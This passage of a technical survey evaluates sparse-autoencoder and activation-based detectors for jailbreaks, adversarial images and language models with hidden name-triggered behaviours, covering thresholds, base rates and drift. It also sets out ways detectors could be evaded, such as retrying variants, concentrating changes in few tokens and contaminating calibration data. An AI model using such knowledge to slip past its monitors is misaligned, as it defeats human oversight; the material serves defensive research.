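Suppose that ordinary tokens score 1 and that a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains ten consecutive manipulated tokens that each score 5. The mean is 1.04, barely above normal. The maximum is 5, but a harmless prompt with a single odd token that scores 8 would rank higher. If each prompt is instead scored by its highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, the manipulated prompt scores 5 and the harmless one 1.7.

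*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows how large these effects can be. Its probes are trained on labelled cyberattack requests, so they aren't anomaly detectors, but they also have to combine token scores. The researchers hid harmful requests in long prompts that were mostly computer code. A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 99% of these attacks. A probe that relied on maximum scores missed none, but it flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. A probe with a ten-token window missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. The probes also differed in other ways, so pooling may not explain the whole gap.

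The maximum token score works poorly partly because the researchers chose thresholds on short prompts, while the harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. If each clean token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, a 100-token prompt would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt almost always would. Real token scores are not independent, but a defender who uses the maximum should still set different thresholds for different prompt lengths.

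Averaging works better when the evidence is spread over many tokens. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize conversations where a mistake could do serious harm. Probes that took a plain or weighted average over all tokens did best, and those that used only the last token did poorly. The researchers suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation. For SAE scores, the right way to combine tokens depends on whether an attack disturbs a few of them or most of them, which the defender may not know in advance.

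### Setting the threshold

As *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out, an anomaly score doesn't come with a threshold that limits false alarms. The usual solution is to score some clean prompts and set the threshold at a quantile of their scores. With 1,000 clean prompts and a target false positive rate of 2%, 20 of them should score above the threshold. This requires no examples of attacks. *At the Edge of Understanding* instead sets thresholds a number of standard deviations above the clean mean. In its tests, 2.3% of clean samples scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, about what a normal distribution predicts. Scores with a longer tail would produce more false alarms under this method, whereas the quantile method doesn't assume a particular distribution.

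Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe a more careful version. If $N$ clean prompts have scores $S_1, \dots, S_N$ and a new prompt has score $S$, its p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S\}}{N + 1}$$

The detector raises an alarm when $p$ is no larger than the target rate. A clean prompt then triggers an alarm with at most that probability, provided it is exchangeable with the calibration prompts. Roughly, this means that only chance distinguishes it from them. The defender must also fit the score on data other than the calibration prompts, so those prompts can't be used to train the SAE, estimate the firing rates or fit the error regression.

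The guarantee doesn't cover how many attacks the detector catches, so it holds for any score, even a useless one. It also holds only on average over possible calibration samples. With 100 clean prompts and a 2% target, the alarm sounds for any prompt that scores above the second-highest clean score. The false positive rate is then 2% on average, but it varies between calibration samples with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. Since no p-value can be below $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of clean prompts, a target of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 of them.

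### How many alarms are real

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are manipulated, and its detector has a recall of 96% and a false positive rate of 2%. The best version of SAEgis has an average recall close to this on unfamiliar kinds of images, and its target false positive rate is also close to the one here. The detector catches 96 of the 100 attacks, but it also flags about 20,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests. About 1 alarm in 209 is real, and reviewing every alarm at two minutes each would take roughly 670 hours.

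In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests are attacks, the recall is $r$ and the false positive rate is $f$, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

On a test set where half the inputs are attacks, 98% of the same detector's alarms would be real. The share is far lower in the example because attacks there are rare. Catching every attack would add only four true alarms, while halving the false positive rate would remove 10,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

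Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about attacks on computer systems. He considered a small site that produced a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He expected staff to learn to ignore a system with many false alarms.

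Later measurements suggest his concern was justified. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study of a real security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13, were true attacks. In another 49%, the rule had correctly matched the activity it was written to detect, but the activity had a legitimate business explanation. An SAE alarm would presumably have the same problem with prompts that are unusual but harmless.

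To account for base rates, the Gemini researchers chose thresholds by weighting false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. McKenzie and colleagues found that their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate. They concluded that it shouldn't act alone where false alarms affect users directly, but could select conversations for a more expensive check.

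Another approach is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the share of alarms that are false, instead of the share of clean prompts that trigger an alarm. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of $M$ prompts from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k/M$ times the target rate, and flags the first $k$ prompts. This doesn't improve a weak detector. With a million requests, a target of 50% and only 100 calibration prompts, the procedure can't flag anything unless nearly 20,000 requests score at least as high as every calibration prompt. Typically only about 10,000 would, so it would usually raise no alarms.

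### When clean data drift

All these calculations assume that clean traffic still looks like the calibration data. If clean scores drift upwards, more of them exceed the threshold and cause false alarms. If they drift downwards, the threshold becomes too high, and attacks whose scores also fall go undetected.

Both happened to a single-layer version of SAEgis when researchers set it up on everyday images, with a target false positive rate of 2%, and tested it on medical ones. With latents chosen using one kind of attack, the reported precision and recall imply that about 41 of 100 clean medical images triggered an alarm. At that rate, the service with a million requests would have about 410,000 false alarms. With latents chosen using a different attack, the clean scores moved down instead. Only about 1 of 100 clean images triggered an alarm, but the detector caught 66 of 100 attacked images,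 compared with 79 when the setup also used medical images. So the direction of the drift can depend on the score as well as the data.

Smaller changes, such as rewriting the instructions placed before every user's message, could also shift the latent statistics of all traffic at once, so a developer who makes one should recalibrate before trusting the alarm again. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied six kinds of edits to 1,000 English prompts and measured how much the latents changed in 27 SAEs. In every SAE, changing the surrounding context or wrapper had a larger effect than changing punctuation or individual words.

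Recent traffic used for recalibration may contain attacks. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that hidden outliers often make the test too conservative, because their high scores push up the threshold. Suppose a defender recalibrates on 10,000 recent prompts with a target of 1%, so that 100 exceed the threshold. If 60 of those are unnoticed attacks, only 40 are clean prompts. The false positive rate falls to about 0.4%, and the detector misses some attacks it would otherwise have caught. At the attack rate in the earlier example, a random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain about one attack, which would barely change the threshold, but an attacker who knew when the defender was collecting the sample could send many more.

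## Tests on misspelt, unfamiliar and jailbreak text

The most direct test on language models is *At the Edge of Understanding*. The researchers expected unfamiliar input to raise the reconstruction error, the activity of rare latents, or both, so they added the two together in an "energy" score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median squared error on the SAE's training data. The weights in the sum are the same as in the earlier score $R(x)$, except for the base of the logarithm, and use firing rates $p_i$ measured on training examples. Because the energy score multiplies these weights by the latents' strengths, a rare latent that is barely active adds little. An activation that simply has a larger norm than usual also tends to score higher, because its latents are stronger.

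### A model that had never seen a typo

It's hard to say what is off-distribution for a model trained on much of the internet. The researchers therefore trained a small version of GPT-2, with 25 million parameters and eight layers, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain essentially no typos. They made each character a separate token, because an ordinary tokenizer might also split a misspelt word into different pieces, adding a second change to the input. They then used the same stories to train one SAE per layer, each with an L1 penalty.

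Each typo swapped two neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one beside it on the keyboard, or changed the capitalization. A passage with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more distinct latents at layer 6 than the clean version. With typos in half the words, the mean energy score rose from 527.9 to 568.7.

The researchers also measured how well the score separated clean samples from misspelt ones, and compared it with two standard alternatives. One was entropy, which measures how uncertain a model's predictions are. The other was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the average, relative to how much ordinary activations vary in that direction:

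$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the ordinary activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Moving 5 units from the mean along the first gives a distance of 0.5, while moving 5 units along the second gives a distance of 5.

| Score | AUROC, 20% of words misspelt | AUROC, 80% of words misspelt |
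|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The Mahalanobis distance is the more informative comparison because it uses the same activations and needs no SAE. The energy score did slightly better at both typo rates, but the reported figures have no margins of error. At the lower typo rate the two scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.07), so a defender might do better by combining them. If they were independent and normally distributed, adding them with suitable weights would give an AUROC of about 0.87.

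At the higher typo rate, where four words in five were misspelt, a threshold two standard deviations above the clean mean classified 98.8% of samples correctly. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations cut the false positive rate from 2.3% to 0.2% and still caught 88.6% of the misspelt samples. These results are strong, but text with this many typos is easy to spot without a detector. The paper doesn't report these figures for the 20% rate, where the AUROC was 0.815. If the clean and misspelt scores were both normally distributed with the same spread, that AUROC would mean catching only about 15% of misspelt samples at a 1% false positive rate.

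The results hardly depended on the particular SAE. Three more SAEs, trained from different random starting points, gave nearly identical distributions of energy scores, even though such SAEs learn different latents. Scores from different layers also mostly flagged the same samples as abnormal. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.87 and 0.98 for every pair of layers. But the researchers measured this with 80% of words misspelt, when detection was nearly always correct at every layer, so high agreement was to be expected.

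A separate experiment suggests that the energy score reflects how unfamiliar a sample is to the model. The researchers fine-tuned the model on misspelt samples grouped by score. Training on samples above the 70th percentile gave a final loss more than 3% lower than training on the lowest-scoring tenth, so the model seems to have learned more from the high-scoring samples.

### How much the error contributed

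None of these experiments tested the reconstruction error as a detector on its own, without the latents. The paper reports that the error rose on unfamiliar text but doesn't give the size of the increase.

The size of the scores suggests that the error contributed very little to them. The first term of the energy score is the error divided by its median, so it equals 1 for a typical training token. If the reported scores are averages over tokens, as the paper's description of its plots implies, nearly all of the clean average of 527.9 comes from the latents. Misspelling half the words raised the average by 40.8, but doubling the error from its median would add only about 1 point. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that their normalization puts the two terms on a similar scale.

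The AUROC figures are therefore mainly evidence about latents. The error could still be informative, since a useful signal could be lost in a sum that gives it so little weight. A fairer test would divide each term by its standard deviation on clean text before adding them, and would also report each term separately.

The researchers note that their method assumes an SAE that explains most of the variance in the activations. But *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a single direction can account for almost all of the variance in some models. Its SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B, a mid-sized open model, explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If typos mostly affect the other directions, a high percentage of total variance explained is little evidence that the SAE would represent their effects well.

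### Harmless text that looks abnormal

The researchers also gave the story-trained model Shakespeare and more modern poetry. The mean energy score was 600.4 for Shakespeare and 558.0 for the poems, compared with 527.9 for the stories. Shakespeare raised the average more than misspelling half the words did, and the poems raised it about three quarters as much as the misspellings. The higher scores are correct for a model trained only on simple stories, but they cause false alarms for an operator looking for attacks.

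Llama 3.1 8B was trained on far more varied text than the small model. The researchers tested it using a published SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on layer 19 activations from chat conversations. Misspelling 80% of the words in a set of TinyStories samples raised the mean score from 771.8 to 858.9, but the clean and misspelt scores overlapped more than they had for the small model. The researchers explain the greater overlap by saying that Llama's training data probably contained many typos. They don't give an AUROC for this comparison. Both groups consisted of the same simple stories, whereas real traffic varies in subject, language and format, which would probably increase the overlap.

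Misspelling 75% of the words in the questions lowered Llama's accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3% on a multiple-choice test designed to avoid questions the model might have memorized. The number of active latents rose by about 10%.

Shuffling words has a similar effect on latents. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) shuffled text before giving it to Pythia-160M, a small language model. Shuffling individual words activated an average of 81 more latents than normal at layer 9, while shuffling blocks of 30 words had a much smaller effect. They counted active latents but did not measure reconstruction error.

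Suresh and colleagues also gave a vision model images of pure noise and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. Many of the latents responded to recognizable things in real photographs. The model apparently represents meaningless input partly with concepts it already has. If language models do the same with garbled text, an SAE could reconstruct much of the activations from familiar latents, and L0 might rise more than the error does.

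Better evidence about the error itself comes from tests on longer text. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) released SAEs with about 25,000 latents each, trained on 128-token passages of web text. Within a month, researchers tested them on 1,024-token passages of the same kind of text. Both the error and L0 behaved normally up to 128 tokens and then rose sharply. The early layers were the worst affected, while the last SAE still worked fairly well up to around 200 tokens. The activations had about the same norm as before, so the rise in error was not just due to larger activations.

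This result supports the idea that SAEs reconstruct unfamiliar activations badly. GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's position to the vector for the token itself, and the first SAE reconstructs only this sum. Its training data included no position vectors beyond 128, much as the training data in the earlier toy case included no changes in the third coordinate. But the result also shows that an ordinary email can look abnormal because it is long.

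Newer SAEs have a milder version of the problem. The *Llama Scope* (2024) SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B were trained on 1,024-token passages. In the last part of 8,192-token documents, their error was 12% higher than on the training data. Llama doesn't add position vectors to its activations, which may help explain the smaller effect. *Gemma Scope* (2024) shows that error within the training length rises quickly over the first few tokens and then levels off. Gao and colleagues suggest that later tokens are harder to reconstruct because they contain more features.

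Specialised subjects also raise the error. The clinical SAEs in *Resurrecting the Salmon* explained about 15–20% more of the variance than the general-purpose ones. A doctor's ordinary question about a patient might therefore produce a higher error than most users' questions, even though it isn't an attack.

### Jailbreaks that succeed and jailbreaks that fail

Jailbreak prompts are closer to what a defender wants to catch. *At the Edge of Understanding* tested Llama 3.1 8B on 9,938 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and used another language model to judge its answers. Llama complied with 4,571 of the prompts, or 46%. The paper then examined the layer 19 SAE's latents on the last token of each prompt.

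Successful jailbreaks activated more latents overall than unsuccessful ones did. Of the 100 latents most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active for successful prompts and 5.3 for unsuccessful ones. Some difference is unsurprising, because the researchers chose these latents for their correlation with success.

To test whether the number of extra latents could predict a jailbreak's success, they gave that number alone to a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around one group of examples and treats anything outside it as an anomaly. It classified 67.8% of the prompts correctly, compared with 54% for always guessing that a jailbreak would fail. It wrongly labelled 32% of the failed attempts as successful.

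This result is much weaker than the one for typos, and it measures something different. Both groups consisted of jailbreak attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would flag harmless requests. The researchers say they weren't trying to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. They also didn't report the energy score or the reconstruction error for this test, so it provides no evidence about whether jailbreaks are hard to reconstruct.

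The successful prompts may not have been more off-distribution. The paper's examples of successful jailbreaks include a detective role-play, a comedy sketch and a drama about high-school gossip. Llama may comply more readily with requests that are milder or resemble fiction. Latents for fiction would then correlate with success even though fiction is common in training data. Longer prompts could also affect the latents on the last token. A stronger test would compare successful and unsuccessful prompts that made the same underlying request at about the same length.

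The researchers then fine-tuned Llama to move its latents on successful jailbreaks towards their average on unsuccessful ones. On 1,988 held-out prompts, compliance fell from 46% to 7%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only 0.09%, and the model didn't refuse more harmless requests. This looks like a useful defence, but it is weaker evidence that jailbreaks work by being unusual. Training a model to represent a prompt like the ones it refuses might make it refuse whether or not the original activation was off-distribution.

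*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) finds that a classifier can separate jailbreaks from benign prompts using activations from early layers. The researchers take this as a sign that the model recognizes adversarial intent soon after reading the prompt. The early separation could also come from more superficial features, such as the elaborate role-play instructions common in jailbreaks. They trained the classifier on labelled jailbreaks, so it isn't an anomaly detector, and their test prompts didn't include attacks produced by automated optimization.

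The detector in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* uses reconstruction error alone, but its autoencoder isn't sparse. It reconstructs representations chosen for their relevance to safety, whereas an interpretability SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation. Its success therefore may not carry over to an SAE trained on general text.

### From accidental to deliberate changes

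An SAE's response to typos and changes of style may not carry over to evasion, because a model can behave oddly without having odd activations. An attacker can also choose among versions of a text instead of relying on one random set of typos. In the TinyStories test, 11.4% of the heavily misspelt samples escaped detection with the threshold at three standard deviations. If each new set of typos in the same text had an independent 11.4% chance of escaping, an attacker who tried ten versions would have about a 70% chance of finding one that did. The attacker would need a way to tell which versions got through, but no knowledge of how the detector works.

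The typos were also spread throughout the text. The small model takes up to 1,024 characters, or roughly 200 words, so a full-length sample would contain about 40 typos even at the 20% rate. Averaging over the sample combines the evidence from all of them. An attack that needs to change the activations of only a few tokens would affect the average much less.

Unusual text does not always make an SAE perform worse. When researchers replaced Gemma 2's activations with *Gemma Scope* reconstructions, the model's predictions worsened most on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings and least on automatically generated mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that the mathematics was easy because it is so formulaic. An attack that made activations simpler or more repetitive might also lower the error, in which case an alarm that responds only to high error would miss it.

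Direct changes to activations are a closer analogy to obfuscation. In some of the 2024 tests on GPT-2, researchers replaced one layer's activations with their SAE reconstructions and then applied other SAEs to later layers. Most of these replacements increased L0 in the later layers, and replacements in early layers tended to increase the reconstruction error too. So a disturbance inside the network can show up in later reconstructions. But these disturbances were the first SAE's errors, and nobody had chosen them to be hard to detect.

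SAEs trained on a base model seem to work well on its instruction-tuned version, even though instruction tuning changes the model's behaviour substantially. *Llama Scope* tested SAEs trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on the instruction-tuned version, using real chat conversations. For one SAE at layer 15, replacing activations with reconstructions increased the instruction-tuned model's loss by 0.090, compared with 0.162 for the base model on its usual text. The increase may have been smaller because the conversations were easier to predict from imperfect activations. Google's researchers found a similar pattern in Gemma 2, although the results were less favourable when measured by the fraction of variance unexplained than by loss. They suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses features it already has. If so, an SAE that already represents those features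 should also reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations well.

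## Tests on manipulated images and on models with hidden behaviours

Typos and changes of style make activations unusual by accident. Researchers have also tested detectors on images altered to mislead a model, and on language models trained to answer differently when certain names appear. Nobody tried to fool the detector itself, so these tests are a fairly easy version of the problem a defender faces.

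### Reconstruction error on attacked images

A vision-language model answers questions about images. An attacker can slightly change an image's pixels to make the model describe something that isn't there, often without access to the model. The attacker alters the image until other, openly available models represent it much like a chosen target image, and the altered image often misleads the intended model too.

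*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, which introduced SAEgis, tests three such attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. The researchers trained TopK SAEs at nine places in the model, each with 32,768 latents, 64 of them active at a time. They tried squared reconstruction error as an anomaly score, but it showed "negligible differences" between clean and attacked images, so they left it out of their main comparisons.

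This bears more directly on the proposal than anything in the typo tests, but the researchers report it in a single sentence. They give no figures and don't say which layers they checked, so a weak signal is still possible. For example, if clean images have an average squared error of 100 with a standard deviation of 30, and an attack adds 5, the AUROC is about 0.55, assuming both groups are normally distributed. The error would then be almost useless for detecting the attack, even though the attack does increase it.

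The attacks' aim makes this result less surprising. If an attacker alters a photograph of a dog until its features resemble those of a car, the activations may be close to those from an ordinary photograph of a car.

### Counting latents that respond to attacks

The latents of the same SAEs did reveal the attacks. To find the useful ones, the researchers scored each latent $i$ on each image $x$ by

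$$\text{score}_i(x) = \max_t f_i(x_t)\cdot\log\bigl(1 + n_i(x)\bigr)$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at image token $t$ and $n_i(x)$ is the number of image tokens on which the latent is active. A latent scores highly if it is very strong in one spot or active across much of the image. They averaged the scores over clean images and over attacked images, subtracted one average from the other, and kept the 256 latents with the largest increase under attack.

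The detector then ignores the strengths and counts how many of the chosen latents are active on an average token:

$$N(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \#\{i \in S : f_i(x_t) > 0\}$$

Here $S$ is the chosen group and $T$ is the number of image tokens. The detector flags an image if $N(x)$ exceeds the 98th percentile of the counts for 100 clean images.

Setting this threshold takes no attacked images, but the researchers used 100 of them, along with 800 clean images, to choose the latents. SAEgis is therefore partly a supervised detector rather than a pure anomaly detector. Collecting enough attacked images may not be hard, since ten were enough for a moderately good detector in one test, but they have to resemble the attacks the detector will face.

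The best version of SAEgis averages the counts from three layers, two early in the part that processes the image and one in the part that passes the result to the language model. The researchers compared it with a detector that uses raw activations from the same layers. That detector checks whether the direction of an image's activations is closer to the average for clean images or for attacked ones, so it needs attack examples too. They also tested PIP, an earlier method that trains a classifier on the model's attention patterns while the model answers an irrelevant question.

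The results are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall. Half of the test images were attacked.

| Detector | F1, same kind of images | F1, different kind of images |
|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, three layers | 97.3 | 94.4 |
| Raw activations, three layers | 98.0 | 82.2 |
| PIP | 95.0 | 79.4 |

The latents were better than the raw activations only when the kind of image changed, for example from medical images to everyday photographs. The raw-activation detector still caught 99.9% of the attacks in that case, but it raised many more false alarms. The precision and recall in the individual tests imply that it flagged an average of about 48% of clean images, compared with about 8% for SAEgis. Attacked images may still have scored higher than clean ones, with the threshold in the wrong place. If so, a defender who could recalibrate on clean images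 of the new kind might find the latents' advantage much smaller. An AUROC would help to settle this, but the paper reports results at only one threshold.

SAEgis also missed its target of flagging 2 in 100 clean images. In its worst result with three layers, it flagged about 22 in 100, when the researchers set it up on medical images with one of the newer attacks and tested it on everyday photographs.

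Recalibration can't fix every failure. In another test, the researchers chose latents using SSA-CWA, an older attack, and tested the detector on the newer M-Attack. With latents from the last of the three layers alone, it caught only 35 of 100 attacked photographs, compared with 95 when they chose the latents using M-Attack itself. The counts for clean and attacked images overlapped so much that no threshold would have separated them. With raw activations from that layer, the detector caught only 4 of 100.

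Latents from the first layer caught 91. The researchers suggest that different attacks disturb fine textures and edges in similar ways but affect features of the whole image differently. With all three layers, SAEgis caught 99 of 100 and the raw-activation detector caught all of them. This is encouraging, but all three attacks make small changes to the pixels. An attack that put a misleading but ordinary-looking object in the picture might not activate the same texture latents.

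EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran an exploratory test that scored images by the Mahalanobis distance of their raw activations from ordinary ones, without using any attack examples. The AUROC for detecting manipulated images was around 0.8 on a standard image classifier, depending on the layer, but no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist such manipulation. Perhaps an attack on a resistant classifier has to add something closer to a real feature of another class, which would make the activations less unusual. EleutherAI didn't test this explanation. If it is right, making a model more robust could make the remaining successful attacks harder to detect.

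### Unfamiliar images without attack examples

Two detectors use SAE latents without needing abnormal examples. They were tested on unfamiliar images rather than manipulated ones, but the results show how informative the latents are when they haven't been chosen to match an attack.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* presents a detector called SAID, which uses SAEs trained on several layers of 1,000-class image classifiers. At each layer, SAID computes the class-based cosine score described earlier, then averages the scores across layers.

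On a vision transformer, SAID had an average AUROC of 0.924 across eight collections of images from outside the 1,000 classes, including textures, handwritten digits and medical scans. The best of seven existing methods reached 0.894. On ResNet-50, an older type of network, SAID barely led, with 0.896 against 0.893.

Some of SAID's advantage comes from using several layers, since the existing methods mostly use the last one. Textures, for example, stood out more in earlier layers. When the researchers gave intermediate layers to a method that compares each image with its nearest neighbours in the training data, that method improved more than SAID had, but SAID still scored higher.

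Sparsity seems to have mattered less. Detection improved as the researchers allowed more latents to be active, levelling off at around 448. In the later layers of the vision transformer, their final version used 384 of 2,048 latents to represent an activation of 768 numbers. This is much denser than a typical language-model SAE, which might use 64 latents to represent several thousand numbers.

*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) used a larger and sparser dictionary on the same type of vision transformer, with 128 of 7,680 latents active, and applied it only to the final summary vector that the network uses to classify the image. The paper found that unfamiliar images usually activate the same main latents as the class the network assigns them to, but more weakly and more evenly. For instance, photographs of wild plants that the network labelled as plant pots activated the plant-pot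 latents. A detector that only looked for unusual latents would miss much of this difference.

Their score therefore compares proportions. It takes the 15% of latents that are strongest for the predicted class and computes

$$D = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

where $P_i$ is latent $i$'s share of the total strength on the test image and $Q_i$ is its usual share for the class. Suppose there are three such latents with usual shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An image with shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 gets a score of about 0.23. An image with the usual shares gets zero, however strong or weak the latents are overall.

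Five image collections appear in both papers, which makes a rough comparison possible. Methods that both papers tested got similar results in each.

| Method | Signal | AUROC | Unfamiliar images missed at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAID | Latents, several layers | 0.889 | 38.8% |
| MDS++ | Raw activations | 0.887 | 39.5% |
| Oh and colleagues | Latents, last layer | 0.873 | 41.0% |
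| Mahalanobis distance | Raw activations | 0.872 | 44.4% |

Oh and colleagues' method missed fewer images on average than any of the 12 methods in their main comparison. But in their supplementary results, MDS++, which uses no SAE and rescales the activations before measuring the Mahalanobis distance, did slightly better on both measures. When they repeated the main test with a different set of familiar images, three of the older methods also missed fewer images than theirs did.

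The averages combine very different results from different collections. On the hardest collection, whose classes are similar to the familiar ones, SAID, MDS++ and the method of Oh and colleagues all missed more than 80% of the images. An obfuscated activation that stayed close to ordinary ones might be just as hard to detect.

### Language models that switch to another way of answering

The nearest equivalent for language models is a test in which the model itself has a hidden behaviour. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on sets of questions about arithmetic, geography, science and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to use an unreliable rule of thumb, which sometimes gave the right answer, when it contained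 one of 16 "Bob-like" names.

Each detector learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. It then had to distinguish Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones on hard questions with new names. An earlier version used only "Alice" and "Bob", so a detector could succeed just by checking whether "Alice" was absent. Adding names made most of the tasks harder.

For Llama, the researchers used TopK SAEs trained on the original model, before fine-tuning. Their main SAE score, which they call the "L0 distance", counts only the latents that are active on a test prompt but never fired on the trusted prompts. They also computed a Mahalanobis distance on the latents, ignoring correlations between them. They didn't use reconstruction error as a score.

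The SAE made little difference. The count of new latents had an average AUROC of 0.737 and the simplified Mahalanobis distance 0.729, compared with 0.741 for an ordinary Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. The best method on raw activations, which checks whether a prompt lies in a sparser region than its neighbours, reached 0.762.

All these averages include tasks where detection was near-perfect and tasks where it failed completely. The count of new latents had an AUROC of at least 0.95 on all five arithmetic tasks and between 0.47 and 0.50 on the other five. No detector worked on every task for both models. Mistral's hidden behaviour was generally easier to detect, and raw activations worked well for detecting it on some of the tasks where they had failed for Llama.

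Some of the failures had causes other than the detectors. On three of the five non-arithmetic tasks, Llama hadn't learned to answer hard questions differently for the two groups of names, so there was little to detect. In a task about city populations, the correct answer for Alice-like prompts was always "true" on the easy questions and never "true" on the hard ones, so even normal test prompts differed greatly from the trusted examples.

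The clearest failure was on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Llama answered differently for Bob-like names, but detection was close to chance with both the latents and the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Since the raw activations didn't reveal the behaviour either, a better dictionary might not have helped. The problem is more likely the first assumption behind an SAE alarm, that unusual behaviour comes with unusual activations.

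Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the SAE's count and the raw Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99. Johnston and colleagues suggest that activation-based detectors mostly draw the same distinctions. That is plausible, but the correlation compares performance on whole tasks, not scores for individual prompts. When every task is either very easy or nearly impossible, two detectors that make different mistakes will still have highly correlated AUROCs.

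A detector can also succeed on a task without responding to the faulty reasoning. The SAE's count did slightly better when Bob's rule of thumb gave the correct answer (0.747) than when it gave a wrong one (0.715), so the count may have responded mainly to the type of name in the prompt. Detecting such a trigger would still help a defender, but some hidden behaviours have no clear trigger.

One alternative method examined how the network computed its answer by estimating how much the answer would change if parts of the network's activity were replaced with their averages. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, this gave an AUROC of 0.957 for Mistral, compared with 0.513 for raw activations under the same scoring rule. The method was worse overall, but this result suggests that a change in computation can be detectable even when the activations look ordinary.

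### Jailbreaks and supervised probes

A defender with labelled examples can train a classifier on the activations or the latents. This tests how well the latents preserve the information a detector needs, though it isn't anomaly detection.

Rahman (2026), in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, introduced a benchmark called SAEGuardBench for this comparison. It covers eight detection methods and six datasets. Raw activations did better on all four models:

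| Model | AUROC, raw activations | AUROC, SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

The gap also appeared with wider SAEs, other layers and nonlinear classifiers. Rahman attributes it to SAE training, which rewards reconstructing directions in which activations vary a lot. An SAE may therefore neglect a direction that varies little but separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. As evidence, Rahman found that within the part of activation space related to safety, one direction accounted for 13% of the variance in the reconstructions but 58% in the errors.

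These percentages fit the explanation, but they don't show that the SAE discards the direction. Suppose that in this part of the space the reconstructions have a variance of 80 and the errors a variance of 20. The direction's variance would then be 10.4 in the reconstructions (13% of 80) and 11.6 in the errors (58% of 20), so nearly half of it would still be in the reconstructions. A more direct test would be to train the same probe on the activations, the reconstructions and the errors, and compare the results.

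Missing information is also unlikely to explain the whole gap. When Rahman gave a classifier both the raw activations and the latents, its performance ranged from 88% to 106% of the raw probe's. Adding latents can't remove information from the raw activations, so where the classifier did worse, it must have used the extra inputs poorly. With tens of thousands of latents and limited examples, it could easily learn patterns that don't hold for new prompts.

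Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs helped to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which was one reason the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that SAEs don't seem to help probes even when labels are scarce or unreliable, conditions in which a small set of meaningful latents might have helped.

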